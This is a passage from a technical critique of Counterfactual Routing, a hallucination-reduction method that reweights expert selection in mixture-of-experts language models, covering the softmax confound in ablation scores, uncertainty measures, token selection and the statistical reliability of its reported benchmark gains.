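Here *L* is the last layer, and $\lambda_k$ is the largest factor by which layer *k*'s update can stretch a small change in its input. The factor $\beta_l$ grows with the number of layers above *l*. The paper then assumes that $S_l(D_{\text{easy}}) \approx \beta_l c$, where *c* is a small constant, and that $S_l(D_{\text{hard}}) \approx \beta_l \kappa_l$, where $\kappa_l$ is the hard tokens' reliance on knowledge in that layer. Dividing the second by the first cancels $\beta_l$ and leaves a quantity proportional to $\kappa_l$. The paper calls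 this a proof, but it has several gaps.

The inequality gives only an upper bound on amplification. With 20 layers above *l* and $\lambda_k = 0.5$ in each, the bound $\beta_l$ is about 3,300, but the actual amplification could be 2 for one token and 50 for another. Amplification cancels from the ratio between hard and easy tokens only if it is the same for both, and the derivation shows only that they share an upper bound.

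Treating *c* as constant also assumes that easy tokens need almost no knowledge from any layer. If the easy set contains many famous names and capitals, a layer that supplies them will have a large effect on easy tokens, which will make it look less knowledge-intensive. For example, if this raised layer 20's effect on easy tokens from 0.005 to 0.015, its score would fall from 60 to 20, the same as layer 3's.

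The denominator is also unstable. The loss on easy tokens stays close to zero, so its average change over 100 tokens may be tiny or even negative. If the denominator falls from 0.002 to 0.001, the score doubles, and an $\epsilon$ of one millionth is too small to prevent this.

The score's meaning also depends on which vector the experimenters scaled. In the paper's equations, a layer's output includes the residual stream. If they multiplied that whole vector by 1.1, RMSNorm would undo the change in size before the next block, but every later update would be about 9% smaller relative to the stream. The score would then describe the layers after *l* more than layer *l* itself. Scaling only the experts' combined contribution would avoid this.

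The inequality ends with the gradient norm at the last layer, $\lVert \nabla_{h_L} \mathcal{L} \rVert$, which drops out of the later steps. Because of the softmax, this norm is far smaller for easy tokens than for hard ones, regardless of their subject.

### The softmax confound

As the example of a single dissociation showed, the same shift in logits raises the loss more on an uncertain token than on a confident one. To see how much more, suppose an ablation lowers the logit of the true token by *a* and leaves all other logits unchanged. If the token's probability was *p*, its loss rises by

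$$\Delta \mathcal{L} = \ln\left(p + (1-p)\,e^{a}\right)$$

With *a* = 0.5 this gives:

| Probability before the ablation | Rise in loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.0006 |
| 0.99 | 0.0065 |
| 0.90 | 0.063 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.02 | 0.49 |

The same drop in a token's logit increases its loss about 76 times as much when its probability is 0.02 as when it is 0.99, and the formula for this increase has no term for knowledge. Sorting tokens by loss therefore also sorts them by how sensitive they are to the same drop, because a token's loss is the negative log of its probability.

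A factor of 76 that applied equally to all layers would not change how many experts Hu and colleagues give each layer, because that number depends on the layer's share of the total score. It would still undermine their interpretation of a high score as a sign that a layer is "disproportionately critical for hard tokens", since a layer that shifted the logits of every token by the same amount, with no preference for knowledge, could have a score of 76. Likewise, if researchers compared a single expert's effects on hard and easy tokens directly, almost any expert would appear to specialize in knowledge.

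Interpretability researchers have met this problem in other settings. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) traces logits rather than probabilities back through the network, partly because the gradient through the softmax vanishes when the model is very confident. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap internal values between two runs of a model, warns that log-probability saturates. Once the correct answer is the top guess, the model can become much more confident with hardly any change in log-probability.

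The choice of measure can even change where factual recall seems to happen. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) restored the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 XL, an older dense model, at different positions in factual prompts whose subject had been corrupted. When the subject was corrupted with random noise, the effects at its last token added up to 1.74 times those at its middle tokens measured by probability, but 0.77 times measured by logit difference. When the subject was replaced with another one, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22.

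A logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer, such as "Lyon". In the table above, it would fall by exactly 0.5 in every row. It suits prompts with an obvious alternative answer, which arbitrary web text seldom has. An expert that raises the logits of all city names equally would not change it, nor would anything else that raises both logits equally, which is useful when the question is about one particular fact.

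The log-odds of the true token, $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$, can be computed without choosing a rival token. They equal the true token's logit minus one term that combines all the other logits, and they also fall by 0.5 in every row. Experimenters who want to keep loss as their measure can instead match tokens on baseline probability, for example by comparing factual and grammatical tokens that both started at around 30%. The drawback is that these grammatical tokens are unusual, since a good model usually gives the next word a much higher probability when grammar determines it.

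### What uncertain tokens are

Even with a corrected measure of uncertainty, tokens that are hard to predict don't necessarily require factual recall. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 Wikipedia sentences in which the next word is neither a name nor a number, as examples of generic language modelling. One begins "Walker added an immense amount of material to the". GPT-2 XL predicted "book", Llama 2 7B predicted "original", and the article has "collections". In another, about a network choosing which games to show, the next word is "broadcast" and GPT-2 XL predicted "air". The predicted words were also suitable, so these mismatches reflect word choice rather than missing knowledge.

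Choices like these are most common where a text can go in several directions. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy at more than a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Of these tokens, 50.64% had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy were largely connecting words such as "however", "because", "thus" and "wait", and words that open a step in a proof, such as "suppose" and "define". Those with the lowest were word endings and fragments of code and mathematical expressions.

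The connecting words also mattered. Wang, Yu and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature, which makes a model stick more closely to its top guess. This hurt scores much more when they did it only at high-entropy positions than when they did it only at the others.

This result is a reason for caution about the hard/easy split, but it doesn't test the split directly. The text is mathematics written by the model, whereas C4 is web text written mostly by people, and the measure is entropy, not loss. The researchers also ranked only tokens that occurred more than 100 times, which would remove most rare names even if their entropy was high. The result does show that a model can be most uncertain on ordinary function words. An expert that helped choose between "however" and "because" would score well on high-entropy tokens even if it stored no facts.

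*Rho-1* (2024) tracked the loss on about 320,000 validation tokens as a model trained. The loss stayed low for 51% of them, fell for 26%, rose for 12% and stayed high for 11%. The paper suggests that the 11% whose loss stayed high are probably unpredictable by nature. If so, the tenth of tokens with the highest loss could be mostly tokens that no amount of knowledge would make easy to predict, although nobody has shown that this tenth and the 11% are the same tokens.

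Grammatical category only weakly predicts how uncertain a model is about a token. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), nouns, pronouns and punctuation ended training with slightly lower loss than verbs, adjectives and adverbs, after controlling for other factors. The same study found low final losses on the later pieces of words that the tokenizer splits, so a single fact can include both uncertain and confident tokens. For example, Llama 2 produces "Constantinople" in pieces, starting with "Constantin", and a model that is uncertain about the first piece will be confident about the rest.

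Saynova and colleagues suggest that a model's prediction confidence is generally higher on prompts where it recalls a fact exactly than on prompts where it guesses, which puts exact recall towards the easy end of a ranking by loss. This may not matter for Counterfactual Routing, since Hu and colleagues are interested in facts that the model holds but fails to produce. But researchers who want to know which experts carry out recall need tokens on which recall works, and a split by loss discards most of those tokens or classifies them as syntax.

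### Missing knowledge and unpredictable text

Statisticians call uncertainty *epistemic* when it comes from a lack of knowledge that more training could supply, and *aleatoric* when the outcome itself is unpredictable. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, illustrate the difference with two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, while "Vänern is" has many.

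To label tokens in ordinary text, they used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. They took tokens on which LLaMA 7B had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits (1.4 to 2.1 nats) and ran the same text through LLaMA 30B or 65B. If the larger model's entropy was close to zero, they counted the smaller model's uncertainty as epistemic. If the larger model was about as uncertain as the smaller one, they counted the smaller model's uncertainty as aleatoric. The text came from Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, so the larger model could not have memorized it. They also balanced the preceding tokens across the two groups, because any model is uncertain after a full stop.

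They then tested whether they could predict the labels from the small model alone. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random token from one group above a random token from the other, so guessing scores 0.5. Thresholding the small model's entropy scored 0.54. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, scored 0.94 with the 30B labels and 0.93 with the 65B ones.

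Entropy did poorly partly because the tokens were chosen to have similar entropies. The same problem arises within a set of hard tokens, because once an experimenter has selected for high uncertainty, the amount of uncertainty is little help in identifying its cause. The probe's success shows that the small model's internal vectors do contain information about the cause, although leaving out intermediate cases made the task easier. When those cases were included, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

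If neither model knows a fact, both are uncertain, and the method wrongly labels the token aleatoric. These are the rarest facts, which the hard set is supposed to capture.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that needs no larger model once it is in use. They gave the small model the text with one of its own candidate answers filled in, then a document separator, then the text again without the answer. They reasoned that the model should copy the answer from the hint if it lacked a fact, but stay uncertain if many continuations were natural. On LLaMA models, the test had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy alone. On Pythia models, it did no better than entropy.

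More recent methods look for disagreement between slightly different versions of one model. *TokUR* (2025) makes small random changes to the weights, averages the resulting predictions into $\bar p$, and splits the entropy at each token:

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\, H[p_\theta]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H[\bar p] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H[p_\theta]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

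Suppose one version of the model gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 10%, and a second version gives the reverse. Their average gives each word 50%, which has a total entropy of 0.693 nats. Each version on its own has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the remaining 0.368 is epistemic. If both versions had given each word 50%, the total would be the same, but all of it would be aleatoric.

Researchers disagree about whether this is practical. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) holds that language models are too large for the epistemic term in this form to be estimated tractably, and uses a variance-based approximation instead.

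Work of this kind also gives some support for sorting by loss. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) found that epistemic uncertainty correlates more with loss than with entropy, while the reverse holds for aleatoric uncertainty. Hu and colleagues may therefore have picked the better of the two easily computed measures. However, the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) concludes that neither likelihood nor token entropy can separate the two kinds of uncertainty by itself.

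Even perfectly separating out epistemic uncertainty would not identify which tokens depend on facts. A model may be epistemically uncertain about the order of arguments in a programming library or the plural of a German noun. More training would help with both, but the plural is a matter of grammar.

### Better ways to choose tokens

The direct alternative is to mark the tokens that state facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) did this for a model's entire training text in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, so that the model would look facts up instead of memorizing them. GPT-4o annotated 1,000 documents, and a smaller model trained on those annotations then processed about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, recording each fact as an entity, a relation and a value. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, the values would be the date, the town and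 his mother's name.

In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to general web text. They checked its accuracy, mostly with an AI grader, on passages from 25 Wikipedia articles. Of the spans their system marked, 89.1% corresponded to real facts that it had not already marked, and it found 97.4% of the facts present. Their released annotations cover Wikipedia and 90 billion tokens of web text, so researchers studying experts could use them without building their own system.

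Even within a marked span, some tokens carry little of the fact. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "born in 2002", where only the final digits may be wrong. The paper's system used Claude with web search to find names, dates and citations in models' answers and label each as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 labels. In a test with planted errors, the system caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items.

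The labels also allowed a test of uncertainty on factual tokens alone. For Llama-3.3-70B, a measure of how much the meaning varied between repeated answers detected the fabricated items with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.87 for a linear probe. Even on these tokens, uncertainty is therefore only a moderate guide to whether the model has a fact right.

Researchers can separate rarity from difficulty by sorting facts by how well known they are. They usually estimate this from views of the subject's Wikipedia page. For example, the test set that Feldman and colleagues use for rare facts has 1,399 questions about subjects with fewer than 100 views a month. But a model's recall depends more directly on how often the subject appeared in its training data. *LMEnt* (2025) counts these appearances, marking 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities in 3.6 billion tokens of training text.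 Its models are dense, but researchers could do the same for an MoE model with public training data, such as OLMoE.

A model can answer correctly about a popular subject without recalling the fact. It can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it knows the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova and colleagues therefore count a prompt as exact recall only if the answer is correct and among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases, the subject passes a popularity threshold, and the answer does not follow from the name or the wording of the prompt. For contrast, they use invented people. GPT-2 XL consistently predicted that "Serok Nuvrome" was a citizen of Ukraine, which it cannot have memorized.

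They inspected 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, a standard set that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, and judged that 510 probably relied on such shortcuts and 478 on exact recall. When they corrupted the subject and then restored internal values, only the exact-recall prompts showed a clear peak in the effect, in the middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. A mixture in which only a third of the prompts relied on exact recall still showed the peak, so an average over mixed prompts can suggest a mechanism that most of them don't use. They also divided each effect by the drop in probability that the corruption had caused, to limit the influence of different starting probabilities.

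The closest control for a single fact keeps the answer the same and varies whether the prompt supplies it. An experimenter could put "Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso" before "The capital of Burkina Faso is", then compare this with a version that opens with an equally long sentence about Italy. Both versions have the same grammar, final words and correct next token. An expert that retrieves the fact should matter when the prompt omits it and much less when the model can copy it.

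The softmax confound also applies here, because including the fact in the prompt raises the probability of the answer. Suppose the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.99, and ablating an expert that merely favours city names lowers the answer's log-odds by 0.5 whether or not the prompt contains the fact. The ablation then raises the loss by 0.37 nats without the fact and by 0.0065 nats with it, so the expert would seem to specialize in recall if we compared losses instead of log-odds.

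## Counterfactual Routing and its ablation of experts on high-loss tokens

Hu and colleagues presented Counterfactual Routing at the ACL conference in July 2026 as a way to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. It changes which experts a trained model runs, without further training. The layer ratio from its first stage sets how many experts each layer gets. A second score, computed by ablating experts one at a time on high-loss tokens, helps determine which ones.

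### The dormant expert hypothesis

A model that gets a rare fact wrong may still have the fact in its parameters. Hu and colleagues propose that the fact is often stored in a specialist expert that the router did not select, choosing instead generalist experts that handle common patterns. They call an expert dormant on a token when the router gives it a low score there, even though it has proved critical on other tokens.

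Common tokens dominate the training text, and a load-balancing penalty pushes the router to use all experts about equally. The paper suggests that this training leads the router to favour frequent patterns over rare facts, but doesn't test the explanation. Load balancing could just as well help specialised experts, since it sends more tokens to underused ones.

A more specific reason comes from Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* For a layer that normalizes its selected weights, they derive how the loss responds to the router's score $z_j$ for expert *j*:

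$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} g_j \, \nabla_y \mathcal{L} \cdot \left(E_j(h) - y\right) & j \in T \\ 0 & j \notin T \end{cases}$$

Here *y* is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs. Raising a selected expert's score moves *y* towards that expert's output, and the gradient shows whether this would lower the loss. An unselected expert doesn't run on the token, so the router gets no signal that it would have done better. Load balancing can bring neglected experts into use, but it responds to overall usage, not to which expert a given token needs. A router could therefore miss a useful expert throughout training, although nothing in the derivation implies that the missed experts hold facts.

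### Counterfactual Expert Impact

The expert-level score is called Counterfactual Expert Impact (CEI). Let $H_{l,e}$ be the hard tokens on which the router selected expert *e* in layer *l*. For each one, Hu and colleagues subtract the intact loss from the loss with the expert masked, and CEI is the average:

$$\text{CEI}_{l,e} = \frac{1}{|H_{l,e}|} \sum_{t \in H_{l,e}} \left( \mathcal{L}_t^{(-e)} - \mathcal{L}_t \right)$$

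Suppose the router selected an expert on five hard tokens, and masking it changed the loss by +0.9, +0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2 nats. Its CEI is 0.14. Without the first token, it would be −0.05.

When they mask an expert, they share its routing weight among the others in proportion to their existing weights:

$$\tilde g_j = \begin{cases} 0 & j = e \\[4pt] \dfrac{g_j}{\sum_{m \neq e} g_m} & j \neq e \end{cases}$$

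The formula doesn't show whether another expert fills the empty slot. The paper defines *g* as the softmax probability over all the experts in the layer. If the sum also covers all of them, the new weights match those from removal with re-routing, but the paper doesn't specify whether the router selects a replacement. If the sum covers only the selected experts, the rule is renormalization.

Qwen3 already normalizes its routing weights, so the replacement is the only open question there. DeepSeek-V2-Lite does not, so renormalizing would introduce the mismatch that caused so much damage in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. The method later rescales the scores within each layer, but this would not fully remove the resulting error, which is larger for experts with more routing weight.

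CEI also includes the effect of any changes in which experts later layers select, though this may be a small part of the total. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, the average size of an intervention's effect stayed above 90% of its original value when later layers were forced to keep their original experts, in both Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4.

### How the scores change the routing

The number of experts that layer *l* runs is its share of the model's total budget:

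$$k_l = \text{Round}\left( L k \, \frac{R_l}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} R_j} \right)$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *k* is the usual number of experts per layer, and $R_l$ is the layer's ratio of hard-token to easy-token sensitivity. In Qwen3-30B-A3B the budget is 48 × 8 = 384. If the average ratio is 40, a layer with a ratio of 20 gets four experts and one with a ratio of 60 gets twelve.

The total stays about the same, but the formula sets no minimum for a layer, so a layer whose ratio is below one sixteenth of the average would get zero experts. The method also relies on some layers losing little when they run fewer experts, which isn't true of the average layer in every model. When Cheng and colleagues changed the number of experts in every layer of OLMoE at once, MMLU accuracy fell from 53.9% with the original eight to 53.1% with sixteen and 48.8% with four.

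To choose the experts, Hu and colleagues rescale the CEI scores in each layer so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. They then add a tenth of the rescaled score to the router's probability and take the top $k_l$:

$$\text{Score}_{l,i} = p_i + 0.1 \times \frac{\text{CEI}_{l,i} - \min_j \text{CEI}_{l,j}}{\max_j \text{CEI}_{l,j} - \min_j \text{CEI}_{l,j}}$$

Here is an invented layer with five experts:

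| Expert | Router probability | CEI, in nats | Rescaled CEI | Bonus | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.070 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.025 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.065 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| D | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.084 |
| E | 0.020 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.020 |

If the layer runs two experts, the router alone would choose A and B. With the bonus, it chooses C and A. D, which had the lowest probability, now ranks third.

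The weight of 0.1 is large compared with actual router probabilities, although Hu and colleagues describe it as a minimal intervention that affects which experts are chosen only when the router is uncertain. With 128 experts in a layer, the average probability is 1/128, or 0.008. *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top-ranked expert's probability averaged at least 0.039 more than the fifth's, while the fifth's averaged less than 0.015 more than the thirty-second's. With a weight of 0.1, the thirty-second expert therefore overtakes the fifth, on average, if its rescaled CEI is 0.15 higher. In the larger Qwen3.6, Chen and Yao found that even the top expert's probability averages only 0.046.

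On some tokens the router puts most of its probability on one or two experts, and no bonus will displace them. The scores for the last few places are still close, so CEI can determine which experts fill them on nearly every token.

The bonus for a given expert is also the same on every token, whether "the" or the name of an obscure village, because the calibration fixes it in advance. Any matching of experts to facts therefore has to come from the router, whose choices the method is supposed to correct. The paper's case studies are hard to reconcile with this. In one, about marriage law, Counterfactual Routing supposedly "activates the expert encoding California-specific family law", and in another it supposedly selects "neuroscience experts" to contradict the myth that people use 10% of their brains. The paper reports no experiment that identifies such experts, and each expert's bonus is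 the same on both questions.

It is also unclear how much an added expert contributes once it runs, because the paper uses the fused score to select experts but doesn't say whether it also sets their output weights. In the invented layer, expert C would get 0.125 of the total weight if the two router probabilities set the shares, but 0.55 if the final scores did. That difference could determine whether adding the expert has any effect. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) forced experts associated with religious words into the selected set across a band of middle layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. At an average weight of 0.55, religious words became 3.45 times as probable as in the unmodified model, but at 0.27 the effect disappeared.

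### Results

Hu and colleagues tested the method on three models and three benchmarks. TruthfulQA asks questions to which many people believe a false answer. Its three measures are whether the model ranks the single correct answer first, how much probability it puts on all the correct answers, and how good its own written answers are. FACTOR tests whether a model prefers a true continuation of a text to false ones, and TriviaQA asks open trivia questions. In each cell, the first figure is for standard routing and the second for Counterfactual Routing:

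| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, top answer | 34.15 → 35.13 | 21.54 → 23.26 | 34.03 → 36.32 |
| TruthfulQA, probability | 53.27 → 54.81 | 31.88 → 43.61 | 53.11 → 54.73 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 40.64 → 44.08 | 29.13 → 45.90 | 19.20 → 21.55 |
| FACTOR, news | 65.35 → 67.80 | 56.21 → 58.01 | 30.69 → 31.82 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 56.15 → 58.15 | 47.73 → 48.73 | 34.87 → 35.32 |
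| TriviaQA | 38.49 → 39.70 | 42.25 → 41.89 | 29.55 → 33.21 |
| Average | 48.01 → 49.95 | 38.12 → 43.57 | 33.58 → 35.49 |

Counterfactual Routing's main result is an average gain of 3.1 points, with 5.45 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and a little over 1.9 for each of the other models. Most of the DeepSeek gain comes from two TruthfulQA scores, which rose by 11.73 points on the probability measure and 16.77 on written answers. The other sixteen comparisons across all the models average a gain of 1.7 points.

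TruthfulQA also accounts for half the rows in the average. The mean gain is 4.7 points on TruthfulQA and 1.5 on each of FACTOR and TriviaQA. But TruthfulQA is an odd test of rare knowledge. One of its questions asks what happens if you smash a mirror, and the right answer is that it breaks. A model could improve on such questions by contradicting popular beliefs more often, without recalling any more facts. TriviaQA is closer to plain factual recall, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite got slightly worse on it.

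The bonus weight was also tuned on a held-out subset of TruthfulQA, using values from 0.05 to 1.0. Performance was steady between 0.05 and 0.2, but weights of 0.3 or more disrupted the syntax of the output. Tuning on a separate subset is sound practice, but it still fits the weight to the kind of question that showed the largest gains.

On Qwen3, they tested the two parts of the method separately:

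| Version | Average on the six measures | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard routing | 48.01 | 38.49 |
| Layer budgets only | 48.42 | 38.82 |
| CEI bonus only | 49.27 | 39.35 |
| Both | 49.95 | 39.70 |

The CEI bonus alone gained 1.26 points, three times as much as the layer budgets. Most of the improvement in this model therefore doesn't depend on the layer ratio, whose derivation is doubtful.

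The paper compares the method with two that don't change routing. DoLa contrasts the predictions of early and late layers, and ITI shifts a model's activations in directions associated with truthful answers. Neither changed any model's average score by more than 0.4 points. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 with Counterfactual Routing beat Qwen3 with twelve experts running in every layer, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain on that benchmark.

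The larger validation used TeleChat3-105B-A4.7B-Thinking, a 105-billion-parameter model from China Telecom, where several of the authors work. The three TruthfulQA measures rose by 1.46, 0.93 and 1.18 points, and TriviaQA rose from 39.95 to 41.62. The lopsided pattern seen in DeepSeek-V2-Lite does not appear here.

Average scores on general tests changed little, from 76.40 to 76.45 for Qwen3, from 49.07 to 48.73 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and from 55.74 to 55.27 for gpt-oss-20b. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is safe. The largest changes were on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where Qwen3 gained 0.80 points but DeepSeek-V2-Lite lost 2.50 and gpt-oss-20b lost 1.60.

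These tests include MMLU, which depends heavily on factual knowledge. No model's average score across MMLU's four subject groups changed by more than 0.4 points. If the method recovered forgotten facts in general, these scores should have improved too. MMLU's questions may concern facts common enough for the standard router to handle, but most of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA also concern such facts.

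### Six tokens per expert

There are only 100 hard tokens. Qwen3 runs 8 of its 128 experts per layer, so with perfectly balanced routing each expert is active on 100 × 8/128 = 6.25 of these tokens. The expert counts that Yoon and colleagues list give 9.4 tokens for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 12.5 for gpt-oss-20b, the other two models.

Those figures are averages. If the router chose experts independently for each token, about 290 of Qwen3's 6,144 experts would be active on two or fewer hard tokens, including around ten that would be active on none. Real routing is less even, so more experts would have too few hard tokens to be judged.

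Engmann and colleagues used 200 positions for each comparison of single-expert ablations, and their 95% confidence intervals extended about 0.14 standard deviations either side of the estimate. With six tokens, the same calculation gives at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is more than three times the largest effect they found in any comparison (0.23).

Removing one expert may show little effect even in a fairly large sample. Athmaram and colleagues removed a naturally selected religion expert from one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B on 64 prompts, and compared this with removing another active expert. Removing the religion expert lowered the probability of religious words by 0.26 percentage points more, but the 95% interval for this difference ran from a fall of 0.62 to a rise of 0.04. They suggest that the model may compensate for one missing expert.

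Rescaling then hides how weak the evidence is. Suppose every expert in a layer had the same true effect, and the measured effects varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. Averages over six tokens would have a standard deviation of about 0.04 nats. Among 128 experts, chance alone would typically put the highest average 0.10 nats above the true value and the lowest 0.10 below it. Rescaling turns these into 1 and 0, so the expert with the highest average by chance gets the full bonus. The bonuses would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, which is more than the average gap in router probability between the fifth expert and the thirty-second. Noise could therefore determine many of the selections. This would be true whatever standard deviation we assumed for the token-to-token variation, because rescaling cancels it.

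An outlier causes the opposite problem. If masking one expert raised the loss by 5 nats and masking any of the others changed it by between −0.1 and +0.1, the outlier would get a bonus of 0.1 and the rest less than 0.004. In that layer, the method would add the outlier for almost every token and otherwise barely change the router's ranking.

A simple check would be to compute CEI on two separate samples of text and see whether the same experts rank highest. Giving each Qwen3 expert 200 hard tokens would take 3,200 hard tokens, the hardest tenth of a 32,000-token sample. This would be a one-time computation, like the paper's own calibration.

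### What a high score means

More tokens would make CEI more precise without making it specific to knowledge. The layer score at least compares hard tokens with easy ones, but the expert score uses hard tokens alone. Take two experts and measure the effects of ablating them as drops in the log-odds of the correct token, to avoid the distortion that comes with comparing losses (the numbers are invented):

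| Expert ablated | Drop on hard tokens | Drop on easy tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Generalist | 0.40 | 0.40 |

On hard tokens with similar starting probabilities, the generalist would have the higher CEI and get the larger bonus. An expert that supports grammar or attention on all text would look like one that stores rare facts. Subtracting each expert's effect on easy tokens would reverse the ranking, giving the specialist a score of 0.28 and the generalist zero. The hard tokens also don't necessarily involve facts.

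High CEI and low average routing probability are not enough to show that an expert is dormant, because a well-routed specialist can have both. Hu and colleagues plot each expert's CEI against its routing probability for layers 22, 29 and 36 of Qwen3, and label the experts with high CEI and low probability dormant. Suppose the router gives an expert a probability of 0.10 on six tokens out of a hundred and 0.002 on the rest, and only those six need it. Its average probability is 0.008, no more than an average expert's, but its CEI is high because ablating it on those six tokens does great harm. It would look dormant in the plots even though the router selected it every time it was needed.

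If the plots instead average the probability only over tokens where the expert was active, they show experts that mattered despite a low weight, but the router had still selected them. By construction, CEI includes no measurements from tokens where the router left the expert out, which are the tokens the hypothesis concerns. To connect the two, Hu and colleagues argue that an expert with high CEI may get a low score on a new input because the context has shifted. That could happen, but the ablation can't show that it does, or that activating the expert would help.

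Testing this directly requires running the unselected experts, which Yoon and colleagues did on four models, including all three that Hu's group used. They took worked solutions that the models had written with correct final answers. At each token, they replaced the selected experts in one layer with each of 32 alternative sets of the same size. They drew these sets at random from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts, favoring those with higher scores, and compared the probability of the solution's next token under each set.

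A token counted as fragile if the alternative sets of experts gave it an average probability of 0.5 or less. On hard mathematics problems, using the best set in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B raised the average probability of fragile tokens from 40.2% to 60.6%. The average rose from 42.6% to 67.5% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 26.2% to 38.1% in gpt-oss-20b. The choice of set made little difference for confident tokens.

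Some of that gain comes from hindsight, because the best of 33 sets, picked after seeing the right answer, would look good even if all of them varied at random. The rank of the router's own choice is more informative. For fragile tokens in Qwen3, it was the best of the 33 on 0.8% of tokens, compared with 3% expected by chance, and in the top ten on 36.7%, compared with 30%. So the router's choice was middling on these tokens, and better combinations existed.

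This is better evidence for unused capacity than CEI provides, but it supports only part of the dormant expert hypothesis. Most of the tokens come from mathematical reasoning, where a better set of experts may have improved a reasoning step rather than the recall of a fact. The best set was also chosen separately for each token, so the result doesn't imply that the same neglected experts would help on every token, which is the assumption behind a fixed bonus. To exploit the finding, Yoon and colleagues retrained the last layer's router to prefer the better sets, which lets the preference vary with the token. This produced small improvements on two mathematics competitions.

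### Shuffled scores and the case for CEI

The benchmark gains are evidence that changing the routing can help, but not that the ablation scores found the right experts. A control could test this by shuffling the CEI scores among the experts of each layer. This would keep the layer budgets, the spread of bonuses and their weight of 0.1, and change only which expert gets which score. If several shuffles gave similar gains, the ablations would have contributed nothing to them.

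The paper's random-routing baseline doesn't serve this purpose, because it discards the router's preferences, which Counterfactual Routing mostly keeps. The baseline runs random experts within the same budget, and it lowered average factuality scores by 2.6 to 4.0 points. Qwen3 still solved 75.2% of the GSM8K problems under it, which seems far too high for a model running eight arbitrary experts in every layer, so the randomization may have been only partial.

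Athmaram and colleagues use better controls. They also add a constant bonus to chosen experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but theirs is much stronger and is added to the router's scores before the softmax. Promoting the religion experts made religious words 7.1 times as probable as promoting random experts by the same amount did. The ratio was 3.7 when the comparison experts were active equally often, and 6.6 when their outputs were of similar size. The choice of experts can therefore matter a great deal in this model. However, they chose experts by the words the router sent to them, without any ablation, so their success isn't evidence for CEI.

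Their results also suggest an alternative, untested explanation for some of the gains on written answers. Promoting the experts for the colon in clock times made the model write strings of digits, whereas promoting concept experts shifted probabilities but hardly changed the text. If a constant bonus affects the form of an answer more easily than its content, Counterfactual Routing might have changed how the models phrase their answers to TruthfulQA, for example by making them more likely to open with a denial.

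Hu and colleagues can reasonably reply that seventeen of the eighteen comparisons in the main table improved, as did all four on the larger model. Bonuses made of pure noise would be unlikely to do that, especially since random routing made results worse. The bonus alone improved all six measures on Qwen3, and the calibration text was ordinary web pages, so the scores can't have picked up benchmark answers. The consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because the six measures share models and, for TruthfulQA, questions. Still, luck alone is unlikely to explain the results as a whole.

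The size of each gain is less certain. Hu and colleagues report no error bars, explaining in the paper's checklist that results on such benchmarks are deterministic or highly stable. This addresses variation between runs, but a different sample of questions, or of the 1,000 calibration tokens, could change the result. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so Qwen3's gain of 0.98 points on the top-answer measure is a net gain of eight questions. If 50 answers changed, 29 for the better and 21 for the worse, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. If only eight changed, all for the better, that would be strong evidence of a real improvement.

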